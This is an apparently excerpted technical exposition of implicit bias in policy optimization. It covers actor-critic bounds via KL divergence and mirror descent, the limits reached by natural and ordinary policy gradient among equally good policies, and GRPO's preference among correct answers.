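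The actor then adds the critic's estimates to its scores, multiplied by a step size θ. Because the actor and the critic are linear in the same features, adding θ times the critic's weights to the actor's does this for every state at once. In terms of probabilities, the update is

π_{i+1}(s, a) ∝ π_i(s, a) exp(θQ̂_i(s, a)).

When every state and action has its own score, this is the natural policy gradient method. In the four-action example, with θ = 1 and exact Q-values, each round multiplies the third action's probability relative to the two best actions by e^(−0.5), and the fourth action's by e^(−1). After ten rounds the probabilities are about 0.498, 0.498, 0.003 and 0.00002.

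The algorithm has no entropy bonus, projection or forced exploration. It also uses one unbroken trajectory. Hu and colleagues excluded resets so that the method could not escape a bad policy by restarting somewhere else.

### The same inequality with a different distance

The proof follows the distance to π̄ through one update, as the classification proof follows the distance to a comparison vector z. For a single state, the KL divergence from π̄ to π is

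KL(π̄, π) = Σ_a π̄(s, a) ln(π̄(s, a)/π(s, a)).

Taking logarithms in the update rule and averaging them with the probabilities of π̄ gives

KL(π̄, π_{i+1}) = KL(π̄, π_i) − θ Σ_a π̄(s, a)Q̂_i(s, a) + ln Σ_a π_i(s, a) exp(θQ̂_i(s, a)).

If no estimate is larger than C in absolute value, the last term is at most θ Σ π_i(s, a)Q̂_i(s, a) + θ²C². Therefore

KL(π̄, π_{i+1}) ≤ KL(π̄, π_i) − θ Σ_a (π̄(s, a) − π_i(s, a)) Q̂_i(s, a) + θ²C².

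In classification, convexity turns the middle term into a difference in risk. The value is not generally concave in the policy, so Hu and colleagues use the performance difference lemma (Kakade and Langford, 2002) instead. Suppose the agent starts in state s and follows π̄, and the state it reaches after j steps has weight (1 − β)β^j. By the lemma, the weighted average of Σ_a (π̄ − π_i)Q_i over these states, with the true Q-values, equals (1 − β)(V_π̄(s) − V_i(s)), where V_i is the value of π_i.

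Write KL_s for the divergence averaged over the same states with the same weights. Adding up t updates gives

KL_s(π̄, π_t) + θ(1 − β) Σ (V_π̄(s) − V_i(s)) ≤ KL_s(π̄, π_0) + θ²tC² + E,

where the sum runs over the t rounds and E collects the effect of the critic's errors. The weights appear only in the analysis, since the update treats every state in the same way. The inequality therefore holds for every starting state s at once.

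Both proofs are instances of mirror descent. This method keeps one list of numbers to which it adds gradients, and computes a second list from the first with a fixed map. Each map has its own natural measure of distance. If the map changes nothing, mirror descent is ordinary gradient descent and the distance is half the squared Euclidean distance. If the map is the softmax, the distance is the KL divergence. The two inequalities then match term by term:

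| Role | Classification | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| What training changes | Weight vector w(t) | Policy π_t |
| Comparison point | A vector z with low risk | Maximum entropy optimal policy π̄ |
| Distance term | ‖w(t) − z‖² | KL_s(π̄, π_t) |
| Starting distance | ‖z‖² | At most ln k |
| Progress term | Excess risk, R(w) − R(z) | Lost value, V_π̄(s) − V_i(s) |
| Link between a step and progress | Convexity | Performance difference lemma |
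| Error from the length of the step | Absorbed by the fall in risk | θ²tC² |
| Error in the update direction | None, since the gradient is exact | Critic error E |

Ji and Telgarsky's comparison point moves outwards as t grows, so the starting distance grows like (ln t)². The reinforcement learning argument avoids this growth by using one fixed comparison point, π̄, for the whole of training. The scores that would produce π̄ are infinite, but KL divergence compares probabilities instead of scores, and the divergence from π̄ to the uniform starting policy is at most ln k.

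Dropping the distance term leaves a bound on the lost value. The lost value is never negative, because π̄ is optimal, so dropping the lost value instead leaves a bound on the distance. The derivation would work with any optimal policy in place of π̄. π̄ is the better choice because KL(π̄, π) is infinite if π gives zero probability to any of the best actions, so a finite bound ensures that π gives all of them positive probability. With an optimal policy that always picks the same action, the bound would ensure this only for that action.

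### The theorem

Hu and colleagues assume that there are finitely many states, that each state's feature vector has a length between ½ and 1, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. They also make two other assumptions, which are more substantial.

The environment must be a linear Markov decision process, meaning that the expected reward and the expected features of the next state are linear functions of the features of the current state and action. This condition guarantees that a linear critic can represent the true Q-values. It always holds when every state has its own feature.

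At least one optimal policy must also be able to reach every state from every other, without being locked into a cycle of fixed length. This condition is much weaker than the assumption it replaces, that every policy mixes, but it still excludes many tasks. For example, a maze with one best route would fail the condition because an optimal route avoids the dead ends.

Given a budget of t rounds, the actor's step size θ shrinks like 1/(t^(13/16)(ln t)^(1/4)), and the critic takes N steps per round, with N proportional to t² ln t. The critic's step size η shrinks like 1/√(N ln N). Then, with probability at least 1 − 1/t^(1/8), every starting state s and every round i up to t satisfy

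KL_s(π̄, π_i) + θ(1 − β) Σ_{j<i} (V_π̄(s) − V_j(s)) ≤ ln k + 1/(1 − β)².

The right-hand side doesn't depend on t and the lost value is never negative, so KL_s(π̄, π_i) is at most ln k + 1/(1 − β)² throughout training. But for an arbitrary sequence of softmax policies, this divergence can grow without bound, because the probability of one best action can shrink to zero.

The probability in the theorem approaches 1 slowly. It is 50% for 256 rounds, and reaches 90% only at a hundred million.

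### How the actor and the critic keep each other on course

The bound on the distance depends on an accurate critic. An accurate critic requires data from an agent that moves around quickly and tries all the good actions, which in turn requires a bound on the distance. The proof avoids this circularity by induction over the rounds.

Suppose the critic was accurate enough in every round before round i. The inequality for the actor depends only on the errors from those rounds, so it implies that π_i is within the allowed distance of π̄. This gives a lower bound on the probability of every best action in every state. The bound is the same for all policies within that distance, so it can be chosen before training begins.

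The floor then limits the mixing time. If π_i gives every best action at least a fraction c of the probability that π̄ gives it, any m-step path that π̄ can take is at least c^m times as likely under π_i as under π̄. Since π̄ eventually reaches every state from every other, π_i does too. Hu and colleagues also measure how easily probability flows out of any group of states, and derive a single limit on the mixing time that holds for every policy within the allowed distance.

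With that limit, N steps of TD learning are enough to make the critic accurate on the states and actions that π_i visits. The actor's inequality requires accuracy on those that π̄ visits. The floor ensures this too, because it makes π_i visit each state and take each best action at least a constant fraction as often as π̄ does. The critic's error in round i is therefore small enough for the inequality to apply to π_{i+1}, and the argument repeats. Each round adds at most 1/t^(9/8) to the probability that the argument fails, so over t rounds that probability is at most 1/t^(1/8).

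### The critic has a bias of its own

The analysis of the critic also keeps a distance term. Let Û be the critic's averaged weights and Ū the weights that give the true Q-values, whose length is at most 2/(1 − β). Hu and colleagues prove that

E‖Û − Ū‖² + ηN E(Q̂ − Q)² ≤ 54/(1 − β)²,

where E stands for an expectation, and the second one also averages over the states and actions that the policy visits in the long run. Since ηN grows like √N, up to a logarithmic factor, the mean squared error of the estimates shrinks like 1/√N.

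The first term shows that the weights stay near Ū even though nothing confines them. Hu and colleagues do without two conditions used in earlier proofs for TD learning, such as that of Bhandari and colleagues in 2018. Those proofs projected the weights back into a bounded region at every step and assumed that the agent started from its long-run distribution over states.

The target in TD learning contains the learner's own estimate for the next state, so TD learning is not gradient descent on a fixed loss, and the distance to Ū must be shown to shrink in another way. Let e be the estimation error for the current state and action, and e′ the error for the next pair. On average, an update reduces the squared distance to Ū by an amount proportional to E(e² − βee′), apart from a small term from the step size. If the states follow their long-run distribution, e and e′ have the same distribution,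 so E(ee′) is at most E(e²), and E(e² − βee′) is at least (1 − β)E(e²).

In a real trajectory, each state depends on the one before, and the current weights depend on the states the agent has just visited. Hu and colleagues handle this by making the step size η so small that the weights hardly change over one mixing time. They can then pair the current state with the weights from about one mixing time earlier, which are almost independent of that state. A slowly mixing policy would require a much longer gap and a still smaller step size.

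### How much the bound guarantees

With four actions and β = 0.9, the bound is ln 4 + 100, or about 101. In the one-state example, the starting policy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 away from π̄, and with exact Q-values and θ = 1 the distance falls to 0.003 after ten rounds. But a distance of 101 would also allow a policy that gives one of the two best actions a probability of 2 × 10^(−89) and the other almost all the rest. Such a policy has practically no entropy, so the theorem doesn't guarantee high entropy in the usual sense, despite the paper's title, *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*.

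With several states, the floor on a best action's probability can be even lower. KL_s averages the divergence over states, and the definition guarantees only that the starting state s has a weight of at least 1 − β. The divergence in a single state could therefore be ten times the bound, and one of two best actions there could have a probability of about 10^(−881).

In the one-state example, only errors by the critic could push training towards such extremes. The two best actions have the same true Q-value, so an exact critic would keep them equally likely. If the critic overrated one of them by 0.1 in each of 100 rounds with θ = 1, that action would become about 22,000 times as likely as the other. An exact critic would not undo the imbalance afterwards, because it would add the same amount to both actions' scores.

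Almost all of the 101 is an allowance for error. In the proof, at most half of the 1/(1 − β)² covers the critic's errors and half covers the term θ²tC². A smaller constant in the actor's step size would shrink both parts but slow learning. Without the allowance, the bound would be ln 4, and the two best actions would each keep a probability of at least 1/64.

Hu and colleagues also prove a sharper version of the actor's inequality. With an exact critic, it gives KL_s(π̄, π_t) ≤ ln k + θ/(1 − β). For θ = 1 this bound is 11.4, which puts the floor at about 3 × 10^(−11). The sharper inequality also implies that no round lowers the value of any state, and that about 1/ε rounds are enough to come within ε of the optimal value, compared with about 1/ε² for the simpler inequality. Hu and colleagues could not use it in the theorem because it requires the critic's error to be small for every state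 and action, including those the agent hardly ever tries, and their TD analysis bounds the error only on average.

### The price of exploring implicitly

According to the theorem, about 1/ε^16 steps in the environment are enough to find a policy whose value is within ε of the optimum, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With the chosen parameters, the average lost value after t rounds shrinks roughly like t^(−3/16), and each round takes about t² steps, for a total of about t³. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of steps by about 65,000.

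Hu and colleagues knew of only one other analysis of a single trajectory, by Khodadadian and colleagues in 2021. It needed about 1/ε^6 steps, so halving ε multiplies the number of steps by 64. It assumed that all policies mix, kept separate estimates for each state and used ε-greedy exploration. Hu and colleagues describe their own analysis as unoptimized.

The constants omitted from the rate could matter more than the exponent. They depend on the mixing time of the worst policy within the allowed distance. In the two-room example, if the agent changed rooms with probability 2 × 10^(−89), the influence of the starting room would take more than 10^88 steps to halve. Hu and colleagues concede that these constants can be quite bad and that a method like ε-greedy arguably gives more explicit control over them.

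They also argue that part of the problem is unavoidable, because a policy can be close to a good one at every step and still almost never complete a long sequence of actions. In their example of a combination lock, the agent earns a good reward only after n correct actions in a row. A policy that gets each one right with probability 1 − 1/n opens the lock with probability about 1/e. For n = 20, this is 36%. Halving the probability of each correct action reduces the chance of success to about 3 in 10 million. Yet with two actions per state, the KL divergence between these policies at each step is only 0.54, far below what the theorem allows.

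The paper, published at the ICLR conference in 2022, proves that an agent can manage without explicit exploration, but it doesn't establish when implicit exploration is better. It also leaves open how far the result extends beyond linear policies and finite sets of states and actions.

Later work greatly reduced the number of samples that implicit exploration needs in theory. Li and Lan (2023), in *Policy Mirror Descent Inherently Explores Action Space*, lowered it to about 1/ε² without forced exploration. But that bound depends on how well every policy produced during training mixes, and the mixing could be arbitrarily bad, as Ju and Lan (2025) point out in *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning*. Ju and Lan reach the same rate while assuming only that some optimal policy visits all the states and mixes. For problems with separate estimates for every state and action, this policy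 must also be deterministic, always picking the same action in a given state.

Ju and Lan's proof is a similar induction with a different distance. KL divergence grows only logarithmically as a probability shrinks, so a bound of B allows probabilities as small as roughly e^(−B). Their distance, based on Tsallis entropy, grows like a power of 1/π(s, a), so the same kind of bound gives a much higher floor. With four actions, one state, β = 0.9, an accuracy setting of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, their formula gives a floor of about 2 × 10^(−7) for the probabilities of the optimal policy's actions. Their critic also doesn't estimate the Q-value of an action whose probability is below the floor. It assigns that action the worst possible value, which is safe because the proof shows that the optimal policy never uses it.

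The combination lock remains a problem, though. Ju and Lan's sample bound contains the factor (k/(1 − β))^(2b), where b is roughly the number of steps the optimal policy takes to come close to its long-run distribution. With k = 4, β = 0.9 and b = 10, this factor is about 10^32. Other recent work still assumes exploration. *Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) requires the policy that collects the data to cover all states and actions, because the critic's update fails for any state-action pair whose probability of being visited tends to zero.

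### A weak bias, not a strong one

Hu and colleagues carried over only the weak implicit bias of classification, which keeps training near good solutions, and not the strong one, which identifies where training ends up. Their proof uses the inequality that limits the distance from good solutions, but it has no counterpart to the argument that the support vectors eventually determine the direction of the weights. In the one-state example, the theorem is compatible with a final policy that chooses the two best actions equally often or one that picks the first 99% of the time. It also doesn't rule out a policy that keeps shifting between these two splits.

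This is enough for the proof, because the critic needs every good action to keep some minimum probability, and the induction works whether or not the policy converges. But the weak bias can't be used to predict which of several optimal behaviors an agent will learn.

Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, make the same criticism, that the bound doesn't determine the limiting policy. In the theorem k is the number of actions, so the bound stays fixed during training, but they read k as the number of iterations, which would allow the distance to grow as training continues. They identify the limit themselves for a version of the method with exact values and infinitely small steps.

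## When several policies are equally good, which one does natural policy gradient reach?

In a problem with one state and exact values, natural policy gradient reaches the optimal policy closest in KL divergence to the starting policy. With several states, a similar rule holds for infinitely small steps, but the distance also depends on which states each policy visits. With larger steps the policy still converges, but the limit can depend on the step size, and nobody has a general formula for it.

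### One state

Suppose there is one state with three actions, which give rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The starting policy chooses them with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the critic is exact. As before, each round multiplies every action's probability by exp(θQ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

The first two actions have the same Q-value in every round because they earn the same reward and lead back to the same state. The update therefore multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the first action stays three times as likely as the second. Each round also multiplies the third action's probability relative to theirs by e^(−θ), so the policy converges to (0.75, 0.25, 0).

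Every policy that avoids the third action is optimal. The limit is the one with the smallest KL divergence to the starting policy:

| Optimal policy | KL divergence to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.51 |
| (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 0.22 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.37 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1.61 |

A uniform start leads to (0.5, 0.5, 0), the optimal policy with the highest entropy. The limit therefore depends on the starting point, as it does in least squares, where gradient descent finds the perfect fit nearest to where it started. In separable classification, however, the limiting direction doesn't depend on the start.

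### Several states

With several states, two actions can have different values during learning but be equally good once the agent has learned to act well afterwards. Suppose the agent first goes left or right, for no reward, and then takes one last action. On the left, one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. On the right, both actions earn 1. Once the agent has learned to choose the action that earns 1 on the left, it gets the same reward either way, so any split of probability between left and right is optimal.

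A uniform starting policy earns an average of only 0.5 on the left. With a discount factor of β = 0.9, the initial Q-values are 0.45 for going left and 0.9 for going right, so the update favors going right. The difference disappears as the agent learns the better action on the left, but by then the agent prefers going right, and equal Q-values leave that preference unchanged.

With infinitely small steps, the probability of the bad action on the left at time t is 1/(1 + e^t), so the Q-value of going right exceeds that of going left by 0.9/(1 + e^t). Integrated over all of training, this gap is 0.9 ln 2, or about 0.62. Starting from a uniform policy, training therefore makes going right e^(0.9 ln 2) ≈ 1.87 times as likely as going left, a split of 65% to 35%.

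Early values can also shift probability from the best action to a worse one. Li, Lan and Zhao (2022), in *Homotopic Policy Mirror Descent*, constructed a six-state problem in which the probability of the best action in one state falls at first. The smaller the difference in value between that action and the competing one, the longer the probability falls. Their example applies to natural policy gradient as well as to their own method.

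### A shrinking pull towards the uniform policy

Li and colleagues designed homotopic policy mirror descent to remove such leftovers. It adds to each update a pull towards the uniform policy, which weakens as training goes on. In each state, the new policy p maximises

θ_i [Σ_a p(a)Q_i(s, a) − τ_i KL(p, uniform)] − KL(p, π_i),

where i is the round, θ_i the step size and τ_i the strength of the pull. With τ_i = 0, this is natural policy gradient. In general, the solution is

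ln π_{i+1}(s, a) = (ln π_i(s, a) + θ_i Q_i(s, a))/(1 + θ_i τ_i) + a constant,

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In one version, the step size is θ_i = β^(−2(i+1)), and τ_i is chosen so that 1 + θ_i τ_i = 1/β. For β = 0.9, the steps grow by 23% per round, while τ_i starts at 0.09 and shrinks by 19% per round. Because each round divides by 1/β, it multiplies the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities by 0.9 before any further rescaling, so earlier policies gradually lose influence. In the three-action example, this logarithm starts at ln 3, or 1.10, for the two best actions. It falls to 0.38 after ten rounds, a split of about 59% to 41%, and to 0.006 after fifty.

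With several states, differences in Q-value keep adding to these ratios. Li and colleagues prove that the policy's errors eventually shrink much faster than the step sizes grow, so the new contributions vanish too. The final policy spreads its probability evenly over the best actions in every state, so in the left–right example it goes each way half the time. The theorem holds for any problem with finitely many states and actions, provided the values are exact. They prove the same limit for a gentler schedule, where the steps grow in proportion to i and τ_i shrinks like 1/i².

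They call this effect implicit regularisation, because the overall objective is expected reward, with no entropy term. Müller and Cayci call it explicit regularisation that vanishes over time, which seems more accurate. Although the pull tends to zero, its effect accumulates, and after i rounds it has multiplied the initial log-ratio by β^i. Without the pull, the three-to-one ratio would persist, however large the steps were.

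Li and colleagues compare their method with the regularisation path in classification, where the penalty on the weights shrinks to zero. Their method takes one policy update at each penalty strength instead of solving each penalised problem fully. In both cases, the vanishing penalty determines which of the equally good solutions the method approaches.

### The limit without a penalty

Müller and Cayci identified the limit of natural policy gradient without any such pull, for exact values, a separate score for every state and action, and infinitely small steps. From a starting policy π_0 that gives every action positive probability, the flow converges to the optimal policy π that minimises

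D(π, π_0) = Σ_s d_π(s) KL(π(s, ·), π_0(s, ·)).

Here d_π(s) is the discounted share of time an agent following π spends in state s. They assume the agent has some chance of reaching every state. With one state, D is the ordinary KL divergence, which gives the limit (0.75, 0.25, 0) in the first example.

The weights d_π depend on the candidate policy, and this explains the uneven split in the left–right example. Suppose an optimal policy goes left with probability q. Apart from a constant factor, its distance to the uniform start is

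q ln(2q) + (1 − q) ln(2(1 − q)) + 0.9q ln 2.

The last term appears because an optimal policy must always pick the same action on the left, and doing so puts it a distance of ln 2 from uniform. On the right it can keep choosing at random, which adds no distance. The minimum is at q ≈ 0.35, as in the direct calculation.

From a uniform start, minimising D means maximising the discounted entropy along the agent's route, and going right allows more randomness later. Müller and Cayci call the limit the generalised maximum entropy optimal policy. The left–right example shows that this policy need not spread its probability evenly over the best actions in each state. This contradicts how they describe it in one of their theorems for a uniform reference policy, but does not affect their result on the limit itself.

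The formula for D also contains no rewards. They matter only because they determine which policies are optimal. If the bad action on the left earned 0.99 instead of 0, learning to avoid it would take a hundred times as long, but the lead in Q-value would be a hundred times smaller, so the final split would be the same.

### Why the flow follows the penalised solutions

The proof compares the flow with a family of penalised problems. For each strength τ, let π_τ be the policy that maximises

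R(π) − τD(π, π_0),

where R is the expected discounted reward multiplied by 1 − β, which makes it an average per step. As τ shrinks from infinity to zero, these policies trace out a curve called the central path. Müller and Cayci prove that the flow lies exactly on this curve, with the policy at time t equal to π_τ for τ = 1/t.

A short calculation confirms this when there is only one state. By time t, the flow has multiplied each starting probability π_0(a) by exp(t × reward) and rescaled the results to sum to one. Maximising the penalised reward gives probabilities proportional to π_0(a) exp(reward/τ), which is the same policy when τ = 1/t.

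For several states, the main step is to replace the policy with a new variable ν(s, a), the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. The average reward, Σ ν(s, a)r(s, a), is linear in ν, although it is a complicated function of the policy. The possible values of ν form a polytope, a region with flat sides, so finding the best policy becomes a linear program.

In these variables, natural policy gradient flow is a continuous form of mirror descent, and the gradient it adds is always the reward vector r. If φ is the convex function that generates D in these variables, then

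∇φ(ν_t) − ∇φ(ν_0) = tr,

apart from components that no feasible change in ν can affect. The optimum of the penalised problem satisfies the same equation with 1/τ in place of t, because there the derivative of the reward must balance τ times the derivative of the distance.

The limit then follows from one inequality. Since the policy π_t maximises the penalised reward with τ = 1/t, every optimal policy π′ satisfies

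R(π_t) − D(π_t, π_0)/t ≥ R(π′) − D(π′, π_0)/t.

No policy has a higher reward than π′, so D(π_t, π_0) can't exceed D(π′, π_0). The flow is therefore always at least as close to π_0 as every optimal policy is. The same inequality bounds the lost reward by D(π′, π_0)/t, so any limit of the flow is optimal and, by the first bound, must be the optimal policy closest to π_0.

In classification, gradient descent and the regularisation path end in the same direction, but they generally follow different routes, and the distance between them can grow without bound. The reinforcement learning flow stays on its regularisation path because the gradient in the new variables is constant, so the accumulated gradient after time t is tr whatever route the policy has taken. In classification, the gradient changes with the weights, so the accumulated gradient depends on the route.

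### How much reward the penalty costs

Designers often add an entropy penalty to encourage exploration or speed up training, and then want to know how far it moves the solution. The inequality above bounds the loss by τ times the distance from π_0 to the nearest optimal policy. Müller and Cayci use the flow to prove that the loss is of order exp(−Δ/τ), up to a factor that is a power of 1/τ. Here Δ is the smallest gap, over all states, between the optimal Q-values of the best action and a suboptimal action in the same state.

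The exponential comes from following the probability of one suboptimal action. Along the flow, the logarithm of this probability changes at a rate equal to the action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the current policy's value. The bound on lost reward keeps the advantage within a constant times 1/t of its final value, which is at most −Δ, so the logarithm is at most −Δt plus a multiple of ln t. Replacing t with 1/τ gives the result for the penalised problem. Müller and Cayci also prove a lower bound with the same exponent.

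In the three-action example, Δ = 1. With τ = 0.1, the penalised solution picks the bad action with probability about 0.00001, so it loses about that much reward per step. The older estimate, which is linear in τ, allows a loss of 0.022.

A practical algorithm solves the penalised problem only approximately. After i rounds of natural policy gradient with an entropy penalty and a well-chosen τ, the bound on the total error shrinks roughly like exp(−√(Δθi/2)). The best τ depends on Δ, which is usually unknown, but making τ proportional to 1/√(θi) still gives an error that is exponentially small in √(θi). Without a penalty, the bound is roughly exp(−Δθi), which is far smaller for large i. So with exact values, these bounds give no long-run reason to add the penalty.

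### Steps of finite size

For steps of finite size, we need a separate proof that the policy converges. If two actions are equally good under an optimal policy, their Q-values in round i differ by at most β times the current policy's loss, meaning its largest shortfall from the optimal value in any state. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities therefore changes by at most θβ times that loss in each round. The standard bound on the loss shrinks like 1/i, but the sum of 1/i over all rounds is infinite, so this bound alone does not prove that the ratio converges.

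Li and Wei (2026) close this gap in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods* by proving that the loss eventually shrinks by a factor of nearly e^(−θΔ) per round. The losses therefore have a finite sum, and the policy converges for any constant step size. Every best action keeps a positive probability in the limit. Li and Wei credit a 2025 paper with the first proof of convergence for natural policy gradient and extend the result to updates based on other measures of distance.

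One of those updates, projected Q-ascent, adds θQ directly to the probabilities, then moves to the nearest valid policy in Euclidean distance. In the three-action example, it preserves the difference between the probabilities of the two best actions instead of their ratio, and ends at (0.7, 0.3, 0), the optimal policy nearest to the initial one in Euclidean distance. The choice of distance in the update affects which optimal policy the agent learns, just as the choice of norm affects which margin an optimiser maximises in classification.

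Li and Wei prove that a limit exists, but they don't identify it for natural policy gradient. The formula for infinitely small steps isn't exact for larger ones. In the left–right example with a uniform start, the final probability of going left depends on θ:

| Step size θ | Final probability of going left |
|---|---|
| Infinitely small | 0.349 |
| 0.1 | 0.344 |
| 1 | 0.296 |
| 10 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 3 × 10^(−20) |

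A large first step is based on the starting values, when going left still looks much worse, and later rounds don't reverse its effect. The last row is consistent with the guarantee that every best action keeps a positive probability, but for practical purposes the agent has stopped going left. In this example, the continuous-time formula is accurate only if θ is small compared with 1/Δ. With only one state, the ratio between the best actions' probabilities never changes, so the problem doesn't arise.

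Other recent results concern the speed of learning. *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration* (2026) reports geometric convergence without regularisation or adaptive step sizes. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that for any number of rounds T and any constant step size, there is a problem on which the lost value is still at least of order 1/T. Convergence can still be fast on each problem if the rate depends on the problem, as Müller and Cayci's does through Δ. Neither convergence rates nor lower bounds of this kind distinguish between equally good policies.

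### Estimated values and shared features

A critic's errors can make the policy favor one of two equally good actions even if they average out to zero. Suppose each estimate has an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, and θ = 1. After 10,000 rounds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two best actions' probabilities has a standard deviation of about 14. A drift of that size makes one action more than a million times as likely as the other, so where training ends then depends little on the starting policy.

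Hu and colleagues bound such drift for their actor-critic but don't identify where it ends. Their bound stays fixed during training, so it also rules out a steady decay in the probability of a best action, which Müller and Cayci thought the bound allowed.

Li and colleagues identify the limit for a version of their method with estimated values, which converges with probability 1. But that version keeps the explicit pull towards the uniform policy, and its analysis assumes a simulator that can supply samples from any state and action, so the agent doesn't have to find its own way to the states it needs to learn about. No one has proved which policy an agent reaches when it learns from its own experience and nothing pulls it towards a particular one.

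Shared features are harmless as long as they can represent the true Q-values. Under the linear assumptions of Hu and colleagues, an exact critic would then update the policy in every state just as if each state and action had its own score, so the convergence result of Li and Wei would apply. If the features can't represent the Q-values, the estimate for one of two equally good actions might be higher in every round, and the ratio of its probability to the other's would then keep growing. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses ordinary policy gradient for linear softmax policies, but with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, so it doesn't settle the unpenalised case.

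## Which solution does ordinary policy gradient choose?

In a one-state problem with several equally good actions, ordinary policy gradient drifts towards choosing just one of them, usually the one that starts with the highest probability. Natural policy gradient keeps the ratios between the best actions' probabilities fixed. When there are two actions and only one is correct, ordinary policy gradient has the same max-margin limit as logistic regression, provided it learns to choose correctly.

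### One correct action out of two

Suppose an agent sees an input x, picks one of two classes, and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It picks class +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)). With each input multiplied by its label as before, and u = w·x_n, the expected reward falls short of 1 by

1 − 1/(1 + e^(−u)) = 1/(1 + e^u).

Maximising expected reward therefore means minimising the total of the loss 1/(1 + e^u). The size of its slope is e^(−u)/(1 + e^(−u))², which lies between (1 − 2e^(−u))e^(−u) and e^(−u) when u is large, so the loss has an exponential tail. The loss isn't convex, but the theorem of Soudry and colleagues doesn't require convexity. If the loss converges to zero, gradient descent with exact gradients and small steps converges to the max-margin direction on almost all datasets.

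The theorem requires the loss's slope to stay away from zero on badly misclassified examples, but the slope of the policy gradient loss approaches zero there. It equals the logistic loss's slope multiplied by the probability of choosing correctly, so an agent that is almost always wrong learns almost nothing at each step. For one example of length 1 with a score of −20, gradient descent with step size 1 would take about 485 million iterations to bring the score near zero.

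With several examples, the agent may never recover. For the inputs (1, 0) and (−2, 1), starting gradient flow at w = (2, 0) gives scores of 2 and −4 and slopes of 0.105 and 0.018, so the first example dominates the gradient. Its contribution raises its own score but lowers the second example's score by twice as much. The second example's slope then shrinks faster than the first's, and its influence fades permanently. The average reward tends to ½, although the direction (1, 3) classifies both inputs correctly.

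Gradient flow does learn to classify both examples when it starts from w = (0, 0), where both classes are equally likely. With the logistic loss, it doesn't get stuck from either start, because the loss's slope on the second example at w = (2, 0) is 0.98.

### Two correct actions out of three

Now return to the one-state problem with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and write z_i for the softmax score of action i and π_i for its probability. Ordinary policy gradient follows the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the scores, which multiplies each action's advantage by its current probability:

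dz₁/dt = π₁π₃

dz₂/dt = π₂π₃

dz₃/dt = −π₃(1 − π₃).

Here t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, and the steps are infinitely small. Since ln(π₁/π₂) equals z₁ − z₂, it changes at the rate

(π₁ − π₂)π₃.

The action that is ahead pulls further ahead for as long as the wrong action has any probability.

How far the lead grows depends on how quickly the wrong action disappears. Differentiating the softmax gives

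dπ₃/dt = −π₃²[(1 − π₃)² + π₁² + π₂²].

Late in training, the bracket lies between 1.5 and 2, so π₃ shrinks like 1/t. The integral of 1/t is infinite, so the lead grows without limit. As π₁ approaches 1, the bracket approaches 2 and π₃ is about 1/(2t). The logarithm of the ratio then grows like ½ ln t, so the probability of the less likely of the two best actions shrinks like t^(−1/2).

A conserved quantity also gives the constant. Under the equations above, e^(−z₁) and e^(−z₂) fall at the same rate, so their difference never changes. If the policy starts at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and each score starts as the logarithm of its probability, the difference is 1/0.2 − 1/0.6, or 3.33. As z₁ grows without limit, e^(−z₁) approaches zero and e^(−z₂) approaches 3.33, so z₂ levels off at about −1.2. Late in training, π₂ is about 0.75/√t.

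| Time t | π₁ | π₂ | π₃ | π₁/π₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.790 | 0.157 | 0.054 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.926 | 0.068 | 0.006 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 133 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 0.0007 | 0.0000005 | 1,330 |

From the same start, natural policy gradient ends at (0.75, 0.25, 0).

If the two best actions start with equal probabilities, they stay equal, and a small lead grows very slowly. Starting from probabilities (0.401, 0.399, 0.2), the first action becomes twice as likely as the second only at about t = 8,000,000. By then the wrong action is so rare that the gradient is tiny.

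The slow decay of π₃ is typical of ordinary policy gradient. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (Liu, Li and Wei, 2024) proved that with exact values and any constant step size, the lost value under a softmax policy is at most a constant divided by k after k steps, but never shrinks by a constant factor per step. Natural policy gradient does shrink the lost value by a constant factor per step.

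### Learning from sampled answers

Developers use policy gradient to train language models on problems with checkable answers. The prompt is the state, a complete answer is the action, and a checking program gives a reward of 1 or 0. There are too many possible answers to compute the gradient exactly, so the algorithms estimate it from samples.

REINFORCE, the simplest such algorithm, samples one action and multiplies the gradient of its log-probability by the reward. When each action has its own score, sampling a correct action i raises its score by η(1 − π_i) and lowers the score of every other action j by ηπ_j, where η is the step size. Sampling a wrong action changes nothing. On average, these updates equal a step along the exact gradient.

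GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO multiplies the gradient of each answer's log-probability by that advantage. The full version also limits how far one batch of samples can change an answer's probability.

Suppose six of eight sampled answers are correct. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If five of the correct answers use one method and the sixth uses another, the first method gets five times as much reinforcement, although both work. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

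Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found that under the average behavior of GRPO, the correct answer with the highest starting probability eventually takes over. This agrees with the three-action calculation, because dividing by the standard deviation changes the speed of the average path but not the path itself. In that example, the division would make π₃ shrink like 1/t² instead of 1/t, and π₂ like 1/t instead of 1/√t.

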